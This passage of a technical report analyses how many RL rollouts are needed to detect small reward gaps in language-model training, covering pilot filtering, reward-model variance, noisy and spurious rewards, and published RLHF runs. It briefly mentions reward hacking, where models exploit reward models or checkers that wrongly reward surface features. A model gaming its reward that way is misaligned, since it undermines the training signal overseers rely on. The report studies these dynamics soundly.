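Kim and colleagues counted the rollouts that Pilot-Commit, GRPO and DAPO each needed to reach the same accuracy target on mathematics benchmarks. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Pilot-Commit needed 1.04 million, GRPO 1.56 million and DAPO 2.70 million. Pilot-Commit needed fewer in total than GRPO even though it uses more per step (12,288, compared with 8,192 for GRPO and 24,576 for DAPO). Across four settings with 64 or 128 answers per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit. With only 16 answers per prompt, the pilot takes up half of them, and the ratio fell to between 1.0 and 1.4.

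Two other methods also favour varied rewards. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues generate many answers and train only on the subset with the most varied rewards. Their method reached GRPO's peak accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. The saving comes from the updates, since the run still generates the discarded answers. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae (2026) keeps prompts of balanced difficulty and reports gains of up to 12% in fewer than half of GRPO's training steps.

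These savings are useful but reduce the smallest detectable gap only modestly. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so even if a 1.9-fold saving applied fully to detecting small differences, the gap would be only 1.4 times smaller (own calculation). Pilot-Commit's filter may make it harder to detect behaviours that spoil a fixed share of answers, because it skips prompts with pass rates above 75% and permanently removes those whose pilot rollouts all pass. These are the prompts where such behaviours take the fewest rollouts to detect.

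### The spread of reward-model scores

Reward models have no common scale, so their raw variances can't be compared directly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts from a small language model, then rescaled each reward model so that its 5,000 scores had a variance of 1. They then measured the variance within each prompt and averaged it across prompts. Because the total variance is 1, this average is roughly the share of total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

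For five reward models they trained themselves, the share ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. In variations on the experiment with a smaller language model, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. A perfect baseline would remove the rest, which is between about a quarter and two-thirds of the variance. A run would need 2.5 to 5.9 million rollouts (own calculation) to detect a gap of 0.002 total standard deviations, the relative size of the gap between the two equation-solving habits. These measurements describe the models before RL began, and the spread may change during training.

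Razin and colleagues also used a separate, stronger reward model to stand in for true human preferences. The stronger model's within-prompt share was lower, at 0.24 to 0.35. The trained reward models agreed with it on which of two sampled answers was better only 55% to 70% of the time, so a good part of their spread was error. More rollouts do not average out this error, because a reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same answer. With enough rollouts, training detects differences in the reward model's scores, but in some cases the worse answer may have the higher score.

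A low spread also slows training by shrinking the updates, a separate problem from sampling noise. In one test, Razin and colleagues divided the stronger model's scores by a thousand on half the prompts, which left every ranking unchanged. Training with these perfectly accurate scores raised the true reward more slowly than training with several less accurate models. On the rescaled prompts, the updates were a thousand times smaller, although the better behaviour was as detectable as before because the gap and the standard deviation shrank by the same factor. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would largely undo the shrinkage.

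### Games and longer tasks

When a model acts over many turns, the environment may add randomness. Wang and colleagues measured within-prompt reward variance in two short games. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the variance averaged 2.49 for a 3-billion-parameter model and ranged from 0.05 to 6.52 across prompts. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses ice and may slip, it averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.76.

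These figures are in each game's own points, so they are not comparable with the 0.25 for a pass-or-fail reward, but they can still be used in the formula. The Sokoban runs collected 128 trajectories per step for up to 400 steps. With groups of four, a variance of 2.49 and equal shares, the minimum detectable gap over a whole run would be about 0.045 points, or 3% of the within-prompt standard deviation (own calculation).

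In the games, reward variance was also a good guide to useful prompts unless the environment was very random. In one Sokoban experiment, Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts by reward variance at each step and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the ranking. The models trained on the two highest-variance quarters solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles, and the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%. In FrozenLake, they made the ice increasingly slippery. Filtering prompts by variance clearly helped when up to half of the movement was random, but the advantage almost disappeared at 80% or more. On slippery ice, rewards vary even if the model makes the same choices every time, so some of the variance is noise that the model's choices can't affect.

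Short games are a poor model for software engineering tasks that take hours, but if the reward for such a task is still a single pass or fail, its variance cannot exceed 0.25, no matter how many turns the task takes. The noise in the weight update can still grow with length, in the worst case as the square of the number of tokens, as Jang (2026) notes in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*. Length affects the comparison of average rewards mainly because a longer rollout takes more compute, so the same budget allows fewer rollouts.

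## Does training need a significant result, or can it add up weak evidence?

A researcher who uses a significance test decides once, at the end, whether a difference is real, whereas a policy-gradient algorithm changes the weights after every batch, however weak the evidence in that batch. Each batch starts from the weights the last one produced, so the helpful parts of these changes can add up over a run even if no single batch would pass a test. The random parts also add up, but more slowly.

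### A model with one adjustable number

Suppose that a single number z, called a logit, sets the behaviour share q:

q = 1/(1 + e^−z)

At z = 0 the model shows the behaviour half the time, and at z = 1 about 73% of the time. Let b be 1 for a rollout that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that does not. The policy-gradient update for one rollout is then

Δz = η(b − q)A

where A is the rollout's advantage and η is the learning rate. A rollout with the behaviour and a positive advantage raises z, and so does a rollout without the behaviour and a negative advantage.

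If the behaviour adds δ to the expected reward, the average advantage is (1 − q)δ with the behaviour and −qδ without it. Weighting these by how often they occur gives an average push of ηq(1 − q)δ per rollout. Single pushes vary far more than that, with a variance of about η²q(1 − q)σ², because the reward depends mostly on other things. Over N rollouts the average part, the drift, grows in proportion to N. The random part partly cancels and grows only with √N. Their ratio is

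drift / random wandering = ηNq(1 − q)δ / (ησ√(Nq(1 − q))) = δ√(Nq(1 − q))/σ

The learning rate cancels, leaving the reward gap divided by its standard error, which is the test statistic of the two-sample comparison. In this model, training uses the same evidence as an analyst who kept a record of every reward, but the evidence doesn't have to reach a significance threshold. The probability that the total push has the right sign rises as rollouts accumulate.

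The table gives that probability for a reward standard deviation of 0.5 and a run of 10,400 batches of 512 rollouts, the size of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. All figures are this report's own calculations and assume that the gap and the share stay constant.

| Reward gap δ | One batch, behaviour in 50% of rollouts | Whole run, behaviour in 50% | Whole run, behaviour in 1% | Whole run, behaviour in 0.1% |
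|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 0.001 | 50.9% | 99% | 68% | 56% |
| 0.0001 | 50.1% | 59% | 52% | 51% |

With a gap of 0.001, a single batch is only slightly more likely to push the right way than the wrong way. About 5,290 of the 10,400 batches would push the right way and 5,110 the wrong way. A majority vote among the batches would be right about 97% of the time. Adding up the pushes would be right about 99% of the time, because the sum also uses their sizes (own calculations). With a gap of 0.0001, adding up the pushes over the whole run would give the right direction only 59% of the time.

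Training doesn't need a significant result. It reliably selects the better behaviour once the reward difference reaches the minimum detectable gap. When the difference is smaller, training is still more likely to select the better behaviour than the worse one, though the odds approach even as the difference shrinks.

### How far the share moves

A detectable reward gap may still move the policy too little to matter, because the learning rate affects how far z moves but not the ratio of its expected change to its random change. Suppose the learning rate is high enough for a gap of 0.001 to raise z by about 1 over the whole run, taking the share from 50% to 73%. The random change in z would typically be about 0.43. At a tenth of that learning rate, the direction would be just as reliable, but the share would reach only 52.5% (own calculations).

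A penalty for drifting from the reference model can have the same effect, and collecting more rollouts doesn't remove that effect. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, the best trade-off between reward and penalty shifts z by δ/β. With β = 0.01 and a gap of δ = 0.001, the shift is 0.1, which again takes the share from 50% to 52.5% (own calculation).

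The cancellation also requires small steps. Suk and Duan (2026) show in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* that each update changes the log-odds of a correct answer by approximately the step size times a measure of how well the update points toward improvement, with an error that grows as the square of the step size. They construct a case in which every update points in a helpful direction but the steps are so large that the success rate falls to zero. They also prove that the success rate stalls below 100% if the useful part of the updates adds up to only a finite total.

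### Differences inside the network

Rereading a question is visible in the text, so an analyst could sort rollouts by whether the model did it. Extra reasoning within a single pass through the network may not be visible, and every rollout in a batch comes from the same network, so there may be no way to sort them. The argument must be more general to cover such cases.

Take any direction in which the weights could move, and let t be the distance along it. For each answer, the score s is the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with t. A rollout then pushes t by ηsA. The average push is ηg, where g is the reward slope, the rate at which expected reward changes with t. If the reward varies mostly for unrelated reasons, the variance of the push is about η²σ²F. Here F is the Fisher information, the average of s² over the model's answers. After N rollouts,

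drift / random wandering = g√N/(σ√F)

In the one-logit model, g is q(1 − q)δ and F is q(1 − q), which gives back the earlier formula.

The Fisher information F measures how strongly a move in the weights changes the model's answers. For a small move of size t, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new answers is about ½Ft². The signal is therefore strong when a move raises the reward a lot but changes the answers little. For one rollout, g/(σ√F) is the correlation between reward and score. Suk and Duan express the same dependence by writing the policy gradient as p(1 − p) times the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, where p is the pass rate. If a move would affect both kinds of answer equally on average, the gradient for that move is zero.

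Suppose that removing some unnecessary internal computation raises the pass rate from 50% to 50.1%. Detecting a gap of this size between two visible habits, each in half the rollouts, took 7.85 million rollouts. Here the number depends on how much else the change alters in the answers. By the same standard, it takes about 78,500 rollouts if the change shifts the answers by 0.02 nats in total, and about 2 million if it shifts them by 0.5 nats (own calculations, using the small-change approximation). If the change only turned a few failures into passes, the divergence would be about 0.000002 nats and a handful of rollouts would be enough. That is unrealistic, because a real change to the weights also alters wording, order and length over thousands of tokens.

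Fewer rollouts can be enough here because the algorithm calculates how each weight affects the probability of the tokens it has sampled, so it does not have to sample from a second network that lacks the extra computation. But if two networks reason differently internally and give every answer the same probability, they earn the same reward. Along a path between them that keeps those probabilities the same, every score is zero, and the reward does not push the weights in either direction.

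### No variation, no selection

In the one-logit model, the push (b − q)A is zero whatever the reward if every rollout shows the behaviour, because b and q are both 1. It is also zero if no rollout shows it, because both are 0. Training can't change the behaviour through q in either case, but it can still change it indirectly, for instance by altering weights that the behaviour shares with something else, or by making the behaviour weaker or shorter when its strength varies between rollouts.

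Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same barrier from a model of GRPO that sorts answers to a prompt into recurring ways of solving it. In the simplest version, with one good and one bad kind of answer, the share p of bad answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η[p(1 − p)]² × (average advantage of good answers − average advantage of bad answers)

One factor of p(1 − p) comes from sampling, as in the one-logit model. The other comes from converting a change in the logit into a change in the share. For a fixed difference in advantage, the share therefore moves about 640 times more slowly at 1% than at 50% (own calculation), and it does not move at all at exactly 0 or 1. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can strengthen ways of reasoning that the model already uses but cannot reliably create ones it never samples.

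The paper compares the average motion to natural selection and the sampling noise to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a finite population. In its approximation, fluctuations shrink as 1/√G, where G is the group size, and also vanish as a behaviour's share approaches 0 or 1. The average motion vanishes faster near those limits, so rare behaviours are still hard to select for or against.

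Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found a related result in much simpler systems. They studied control problems, such as steering a moving point to a target, in which the controller adds random noise to its actions. For these problems they calculated the variance of a basic policy-gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient. This ratio typically rose as the controller approached the best policy, which is deterministic, and in some cases it grew without limit. Exact gradients led smoothly to the optimum, but sampled gradients produced oscillations near it, and in one example a single inaccurate step ruined a nearly optimal controller. In the one-logit model, the corresponding ratio is σ²/(δ²q(1 − q)) per rollout, which also grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. Han and Yang did not include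 baselines, so their figures don't carry over to GRPO, but both analyses imply that a policy becomes harder to improve as its behaviour varies less.

Rad and colleagues' model also predicts a shift that doesn't depend on reward differences. If several kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, the one with the largest initial share should eventually displace the others, because the policy samples it more often and it therefore receives credit more often.

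This effect can be much stronger than a small reward gap. Suppose a common correct method has a share of 40%, a rarer correct method 20% and wrong answers 40%, each with its own logit. The common method's logit rises twice as fast as the rarer one's. An extra 0.001 of expected reward for the rarer method would close only about 0.3% of the difference between those rates (own calculation). More rollouts would not help, because this effect and the effect of the reward gap both grow in proportion to N. This effect fades only as wrong answers disappear. It does not arise with two behaviours and a single logit, so it depends on how a real network represents its alternatives, which is hard to know for any particular habit.

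### Shrinking the gap with a noisy checker

The simple model makes predictions that researchers can test by controlling the reward gap. Rad and colleagues did this by making a checker unreliable. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of correct answers that the checker passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of wrong answers that it passes. If the errors are otherwise random, the expected reward is

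FPR + J × (probability that the answer is correct), with J = TPR − FPR

Subtracting the baseline removes the constant FPR, leaving a reward gap of Jδ instead of δ. A checker that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. It shrinks a gap of 0.001 to 0.0007 and roughly doubles the rollouts needed to detect it, from 7.85 million to 15.9 million at a true pass rate of 50% (own calculation).

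Rad and colleagues predict from their equation that accuracy rises when J is positive, drifts without direction when J is zero, and collapses when J is negative. As long as J is above zero, noise should slow learning without changing the final accuracy.

They tested this on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each run made two passes through 10,239 training prompts, with eight answers per prompt, for a total of 1,410 updates. A program ran tests to mark each answer right or wrong, then flipped some of the marks at random. The table gives accuracy on 594 separate problems, averaged over five runs per setting. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

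| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. Training can clearly make use of rewards that are wrong much of the time.

The speeds fit less well. Measured in log-odds, the drop at J = −0.1 is nearly eight times as large as the improvement at J = 1 (own calculation), although J is only a tenth as far from zero. Rad and colleagues suggest part of the discrepancy comes from answers that grew too long. The software cut these off and gave them zero reward, which lowered the effective J further.

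At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which may be because they add more variance to the reward. At the model's initial accuracy, a 70% false-positive rate produces about five times the reward variance of a 70% false-negative rate, for the same gap (own calculation). Rad and colleagues instead link the asymmetry to how quickly errors disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts that a checker with no false negatives would do better, and here it did worse.

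The reward gaps in these experiments are large. If the behaviour is answering correctly, the gap between right and wrong answers is J, and the smallest nonzero J tested had an absolute value of 0.1. Each run had about 164,000 rollouts, enough to detect a gap as small as roughly 0.01 (own calculation). The results therefore confirm that the sign of a large gap sets the direction of learning, but they do not test whether training can accumulate the effect of a gap too small to detect in any one batch.

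Other experiments support the simple account only in part. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards. J was still 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. A drift penalty can also lower the final accuracy, because training then settles at a balance between reward and penalty that depends on J, as Rad and colleagues' own derivation shows. Noise therefore affects the speed of training but not the final accuracy when there is no drift penalty and training runs long enough.

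Random errors shrink the reward gap between right and wrong answers, while systematic errors create new gaps between other behaviours. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers with a particular feature. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the feature was the word "python" and levelled off at 64.3% when it was the opening word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A feature that earned the undeserved reward only half the time did not spread. In these tests, the damage increased with the feature's reward advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. The one-logit model has the same dependence for rare behaviours, since q(1 − q)δ is then close to qδ.

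### Random rewards, a gap of zero

In the run with J = 0, the reward for each answer was effectively a coin flip, and accuracy hardly changed. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, got a very different result with coin-flip rewards on another model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and gave every answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, whatever it contained. All behaviours then have the same expected reward, so δ is exactly zero, and the one-logit model predicts random wandering with no preferred direction.

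Accuracy on MATH-500 nevertheless rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct rewards. Much of the change involved the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Under random rewards, the share with code gradually rose to as much as 95.6%.

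Shao and colleagues also tried other reward probabilities, and accuracy eventually rose by a similar amount even when each answer had only a 0.1% chance of a reward. At that rate, only about one of the 64 groups of 16 answers in each batch would contain a reward (own calculation). With no rewards, nothing changed. Llama and OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

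### Can clipping explain the gains?

Shao and colleagues proposed that the direction came from clipping, one of GRPO's safeguards against overly large updates. Their set-up generated 1,024 answers at a time and used them for eight updates. After the first update, the current model differs from the one that wrote the answers, and clipping compares the probabilities that the two models give each token. Once a token has become more than 20% likelier, further increases add nothing to the training objective, and the same applies to further decreases once it has become more than 20% less likely.

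With random rewards and no clipping, the average push on a token's probability is zero because positive and negative advantages cancel out. With clipping, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, only negative advantages still affect it, and they push it back down. A token that starts at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but one that starts at 85% never can, because it would need a probability of 102%. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry favours whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that included writing code, which happened to correlate with correct answers.

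Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping explained the improvement by turning it off, either directly or by choosing batch sizes at which it could never take effect. On average, accuracy no longer improved. However, the runs without the clipping term varied widely with the random seed, and some still reached high accuracy. The runs with changed batch sizes were steadier, but they also made an eighth as many updates. The first version of the paper presented clipping as one hypothesis among possible others, but the abstract of a February 2026 revision presents it as the explanation.

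Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the random-reward training on the same model and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the clipping correction is at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped term. They argue that clipping makes the model's answers less varied but does not supply a useful learning signal.

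The repeated runs are better evidence than the calculation, because the size of the clipping correction alone doesn't show whether clipping matters over a long run. Chen and colleagues compare the typical sizes of the two terms, but under random rewards the unclipped term averages to zero. Its sum over N independent contributions therefore grows with √N, whereas a consistent push grows with N. If the clipping correction always pointed the same way, a push 17 times smaller than the noise would equal it after about 300 contributions (own calculation). The bound allows the correction to be much smaller than that, and some of it is probably noise as well.

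Chen and colleagues also found gains in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its updates became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen model did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement when the training problems were harder. Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards harmfully mislabel fewer of their answers.

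Their formulas account for the steadiness of strong models better than they account for the gains. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, perfect rewards would provide a push of n(G − n)/G toward correct answers. Random rewards remove all of that push in expectation, so the expected push is zero for strong and weak models alike (own calculation). The variance they derive, n(G − n)/(4G), is the random wandering of the one-logit model with correctness as the behaviour. It shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy, so a strong model should fluctuate less, but it gives no reason to expect improvement.

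### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Some of the gain may come from contamination of the test set. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. That suggests the Qwen model had seen many of them in pretraining. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. Shao and colleagues had also reported, in the first version of their paper, that the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' release.

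*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers. In its tests of the network's internals, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule would also include questions where the model improved for another reason, such as writing code more often. Memorisation explains why a small change in behaviour can produce a large change in score, but it doesn't by itself explain why random rewards would favour recall.

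Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several RL papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, measured their untrained models incorrectly and so overstated the improvement. Shao and colleagues' own results partly support this. Simply making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, and even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could help. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

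Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved, which seems right because the results depend so much on the seed, the prompt and the model. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in their review used a Qwen model. A low starting score can exaggerate the gain in accuracy, but it does not explain why the share of answers with code kept rising during training.

That rise is large compared with what a small reward gap could produce. Under most of the other rewards, the share of answers with code went from 65% to about 90% within 15 steps. If this increase came from a reward gap of 0.33, the difference in accuracy between answers with and without code, then a gap of 0.001 would shift the log-odds of writing code by about 0.1 over 300 steps, whereas random rewards shifted them by about 2.5 (own calculation). The estimate is crude because code may be more common on easier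 problems and some of those rewards did not depend on correct answers. It still suggests that influences unrelated to reward can change a common behavior much more than a reward gap of 0.001 can.

A behaviour can therefore spread during training without having earned more reward. If it spreads even though it slightly lowers reward, the reason may not be that there were too few rollouts to detect the difference. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a control. For a small reward gap, the useful comparison is between several runs with the real reward and several with random rewards, all from the same starting model. A single pair would not be enough, because chance alone can change how often the behaviour appears in either run.

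## What gaps could published RLHF runs detect?

Developers have published rollout counts for several RLHF runs, ranging from about 100,000 to a million. If two behaviours are equally common, runs of that size can detect gaps as small as roughly 0.006 to 0.018 standard deviations of the reward-model score. Whether readers would notice such a gap depends on how large a difference in answer quality one standard deviation represents.

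### A score without a natural scale

The zero point of a reward-model score is arbitrary, so developers can choose it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set it so that answers written by its human labellers scored zero on average.

The zero point can also shift between kinds of prompt. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post-training recipe from Amazon, used one open reward model to score three public sets of human comparisons. In one set the rejected answers averaged 12.08 points, while in another, HH-RLHF, the preferred answers averaged −4.23. The difference mostly reflects the kinds of prompt and answer in each set, so it doesn't show that the rejected answers were better.

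The size of a point varies too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one extra point multiplies the odds of being preferred by e, about 2.7, but training choices can stretch the scale. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) added a margin to the loss that required larger score differences for pairs that annotators had rated as clearly different, so its score differences are no longer simple log-odds. On HH-RLHF, the open reward model scored the preferred answers an average of 4.18 points above the rejected ones. If this difference were log-odds, people would choose the better answer 98.5% of the time. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. The figures come from different data, but they suggest that a point from the open reward model reflects a much weaker preference than the formula implies.

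The gaps below are therefore in units of σ, here the standard deviation of the score among answers to the same prompt.

### From standard deviations to preferences

The Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of 1/4 where two answers score the same, so an answer that scores x points higher is preferred with probability of about 0.5 + x/4 when x is small. A difference of 0.02 points gives a preference rate of about 50.5%.

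*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that the human-written summaries filtered out of its data scored more than 0.5 points worse on average. The approximation is still good at a gap of 0.5 points, giving 62.5% where the formula gives 62.2%. At 2 points it is poor, giving 100% where the formula gives 88%.

Labeller agreement gives a rough estimate of σ, the standard deviation of scores, in points. If labellers disagree only as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and scores follow a bell curve, the 72.6% agreement rate corresponds to a σ of about 1.7 points (own calculation). A gap of 0.01σ is then 0.017 points, and people would prefer the better behaviour about 50.4% of the time.

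That rate applies to two answers that are equally good apart from the behaviour. In randomly drawn pairs, other differences usually determine which answer wins, so the same gap shifts the win rate by only about x/7 (own calculation).

### The early runs, 2020 to 2023

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They had 287,790 posts for RL, held out about 5%, and trained for a million episodes, with 512 rollouts per batch for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 256 for one with 6.7 billion. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that takes its baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward. They made four optimisation passes over each batch; the extra passes can move the weights further but add no new evidence about which behaviour scores better. A million rollouts give a minimum detectable gap of 0.0056σ (own calculation).

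InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general instructions. Ouyang and colleagues report 256,000 episodes, or 500 batches of 512, with about 31,000 unique prompts. The minimum detectable gap is 0.011σ, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 50.5% (own calculation).

The PPO training for *Llama 2* lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 rollouts each, or 102,400 to 204,800 rollouts in total. Meta used PPO only in the later versions of the chat model. Earlier versions relied on rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt and is then trained to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. This method also selects for small score differences, but it discards most of the information in the scores. With ten answers per prompt, it needs about four times as many scored answers as a comparison of averages to detect a given gap (own calculation).

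### Reward models and model judges in 2025 and 2026

Only the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's training used preference rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the first RL stage used batches of 512 rollouts and that the second stage kept most of the same settings, with a lower sampling temperature as the main change. If the batch size stayed at 512, the last 400 steps produced 204,800 rollouts. At most that many were scored by preference, because the batches also contained reasoning questions with rule-based rewards. If only half the rollouts had preference rewards, the minimum detectable gap would rise from 0.012σ to 0.0175σ (own calculation).

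DeepSeek-V3 provided the preferences used to train this stage's helpfulness reward model. It judged each pair of answers four times, and DeepSeek-AI kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear average difference. The reward model therefore saw no near-ties in training, so its scores may not reliably reflect very small differences in quality.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for NVIDIA's reasoning models, begins RL with a longer RLHF stage of around 800 steps, with a batch size of 128 and eight rollouts per prompt. The stage produced about 819,000 rollouts if the batch size counts prompts, or about 102,000 if it counts rollouts.

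In the Amazon recipe, RLHF is the last of eight stages. Each iteration sampled five answers to each of 768 prompts, and Chang and colleagues released the model from iteration 29, after about 111,000 rollouts. An earlier stage trained the model to follow instructions, with another language model grading answers against a rubric. At 4,096 answers per step, that stage would need about 77 steps to detect a gap of 0.01σ (own calculation). Any inconsistency in the grades the grading model gives the same answer adds to σ.

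The table applies the same formulas to all six RLHF runs, assuming that each behaviour appears in half the rollouts and that the baseline is perfect. The last column uses the estimate of 1.7 points per standard deviation. All figures except the rollout counts are this report's calculations.

| Run | Rollouts | Minimum detectable gap | One-standard-error gap | Preference rate at the minimum detectable gap |
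|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | 1,000,000 | 0.0056σ | 0.0020σ | 50.2% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 256,000 | 0.011σ | 0.0040σ | 50.5% |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 102,400 to 204,800 | 0.0175σ to 0.012σ | 0.0063σ to 0.0044σ | 50.7% to 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last 400 steps, 2025 | at most 204,800 | at least 0.012σ | at least 0.0044σ | at least 50.5% |
| Nemotron-Cascade, 2025 | about 819,000 | 0.0062σ | 0.0022σ | 50.3% |
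| Rufus-Air, 2026 | about 111,000 | 0.017σ | 0.0060σ | 50.7% |

Real baselines are imperfect, which raises these thresholds. With five answers per prompt, as in Rufus-Air, the error in the group mean raises the minimum detectable gap by about 12%, to 0.019σ (own calculation).

The two equation-solving habits differed by 0.002 standard deviations, and none of these runs could detect a gap that small with the usual test. The accumulated evidence would still favor the habit with the higher reward about 84% of the time in the summary run, 69% in InstructGPT and 63% in Rufus-Air (own calculation).

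Large differences are easier to detect. Over the 29 iterations of Rufus-Air's RLHF stage, the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 38.6% to 53.0%.

The largest run in the table is also the oldest, partly because developers have reason to stop RLHF early even when they could run more rollouts. DeepSeek-AI kept its preference stage short to avoid reward hacking. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last partly to give the model less time to exploit the reward model, and Meta used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. More computing power alone may therefore not let RLHF detect much smaller reward differences.

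### When other rewards drown out the preference score

Many runs add other terms to the reward-model score, which can hide small differences in preference. When an answer to an English prompt mixed in another language, the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade* gave it the lowest score in the batch minus 10 points. With σ at 1.7 points, one such answer in a group of eight would more than double the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the differences among the other seven answers would shrink by more than half (own calculation).

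A later stage of the same recipe combined the reward model with an automatic check of whether the answer followed the instructions. Answers that failed the check earned 0, and the others earned 1 plus a number between 0 and 1 that rose with the reward-model score. If half the answers pass, most of the variation in the combined reward comes from the check. A difference of 0.01 standard deviations in the reward-model score is then only about 0.0014 standard deviations of the combined reward, so detecting it takes about 55 times as many rollouts.

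The dedicated reasoning models did this training in two parts, with about 800 steps in total and the same batch size as the RLHF stage. With equal numbers of rollouts, the smallest detectable difference in the reward-model score would be about 0.046σ, compared with 0.0062σ when that score was the main reward (own calculations).

The drift penalty also limits how far a detectable gap can shift the model's behaviour. The shift in log-odds equals the gap in points divided by the penalty coefficient. Stiennon and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, so at their minimum detectable gap of about 0.0095 points, a behaviour that starts at 50% of rollouts would settle at about 55%. InstructGPT had a weaker penalty, with a coefficient of 0.02, and a larger minimum detectable gap, so the same behaviour would settle at about 72% (own calculations). *Nemotron-Cascade* removed the penalty altogether.

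### Seeing the same prompts again

The 256,000 InstructGPT episodes covered about 31,000 prompts, so each prompt was used about eight times. In the summary run, each post was used between three and four times. New answers to an old prompt add evidence about which behaviour scores better on that prompt, but not about prompts outside the training set.

This matters when a behaviour helps on some prompts and hurts on others, as bulleted lists might. Let ω be the standard deviation of the true gap from one prompt to the next, and m the number of distinct prompts. The estimated average gap then has a variance of

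4σ²/N on the training prompts, and 4σ²/N + ω²/m on new prompts of the same kind.

More rollouts reduce only the first term, so reducing the second requires more prompts. If ω is half of σ, which would be a large variation, the minimum detectable gap for InstructGPT is 0.011σ on its own prompts and about 0.014σ on new ones. Ten times as many rollouts on the same 31,000 prompts would lower these figures to 0.0035σ and 0.0087σ. Even unlimited rollouts on those prompts could not lower the gap for new prompts below 0.0080σ (own calculations).

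Policy-gradient updates follow the average reward gap on the training prompts. Reusing the same prompts many times can therefore make a run reliably favour a habit that scores well on them by coincidence but has no advantage elsewhere.

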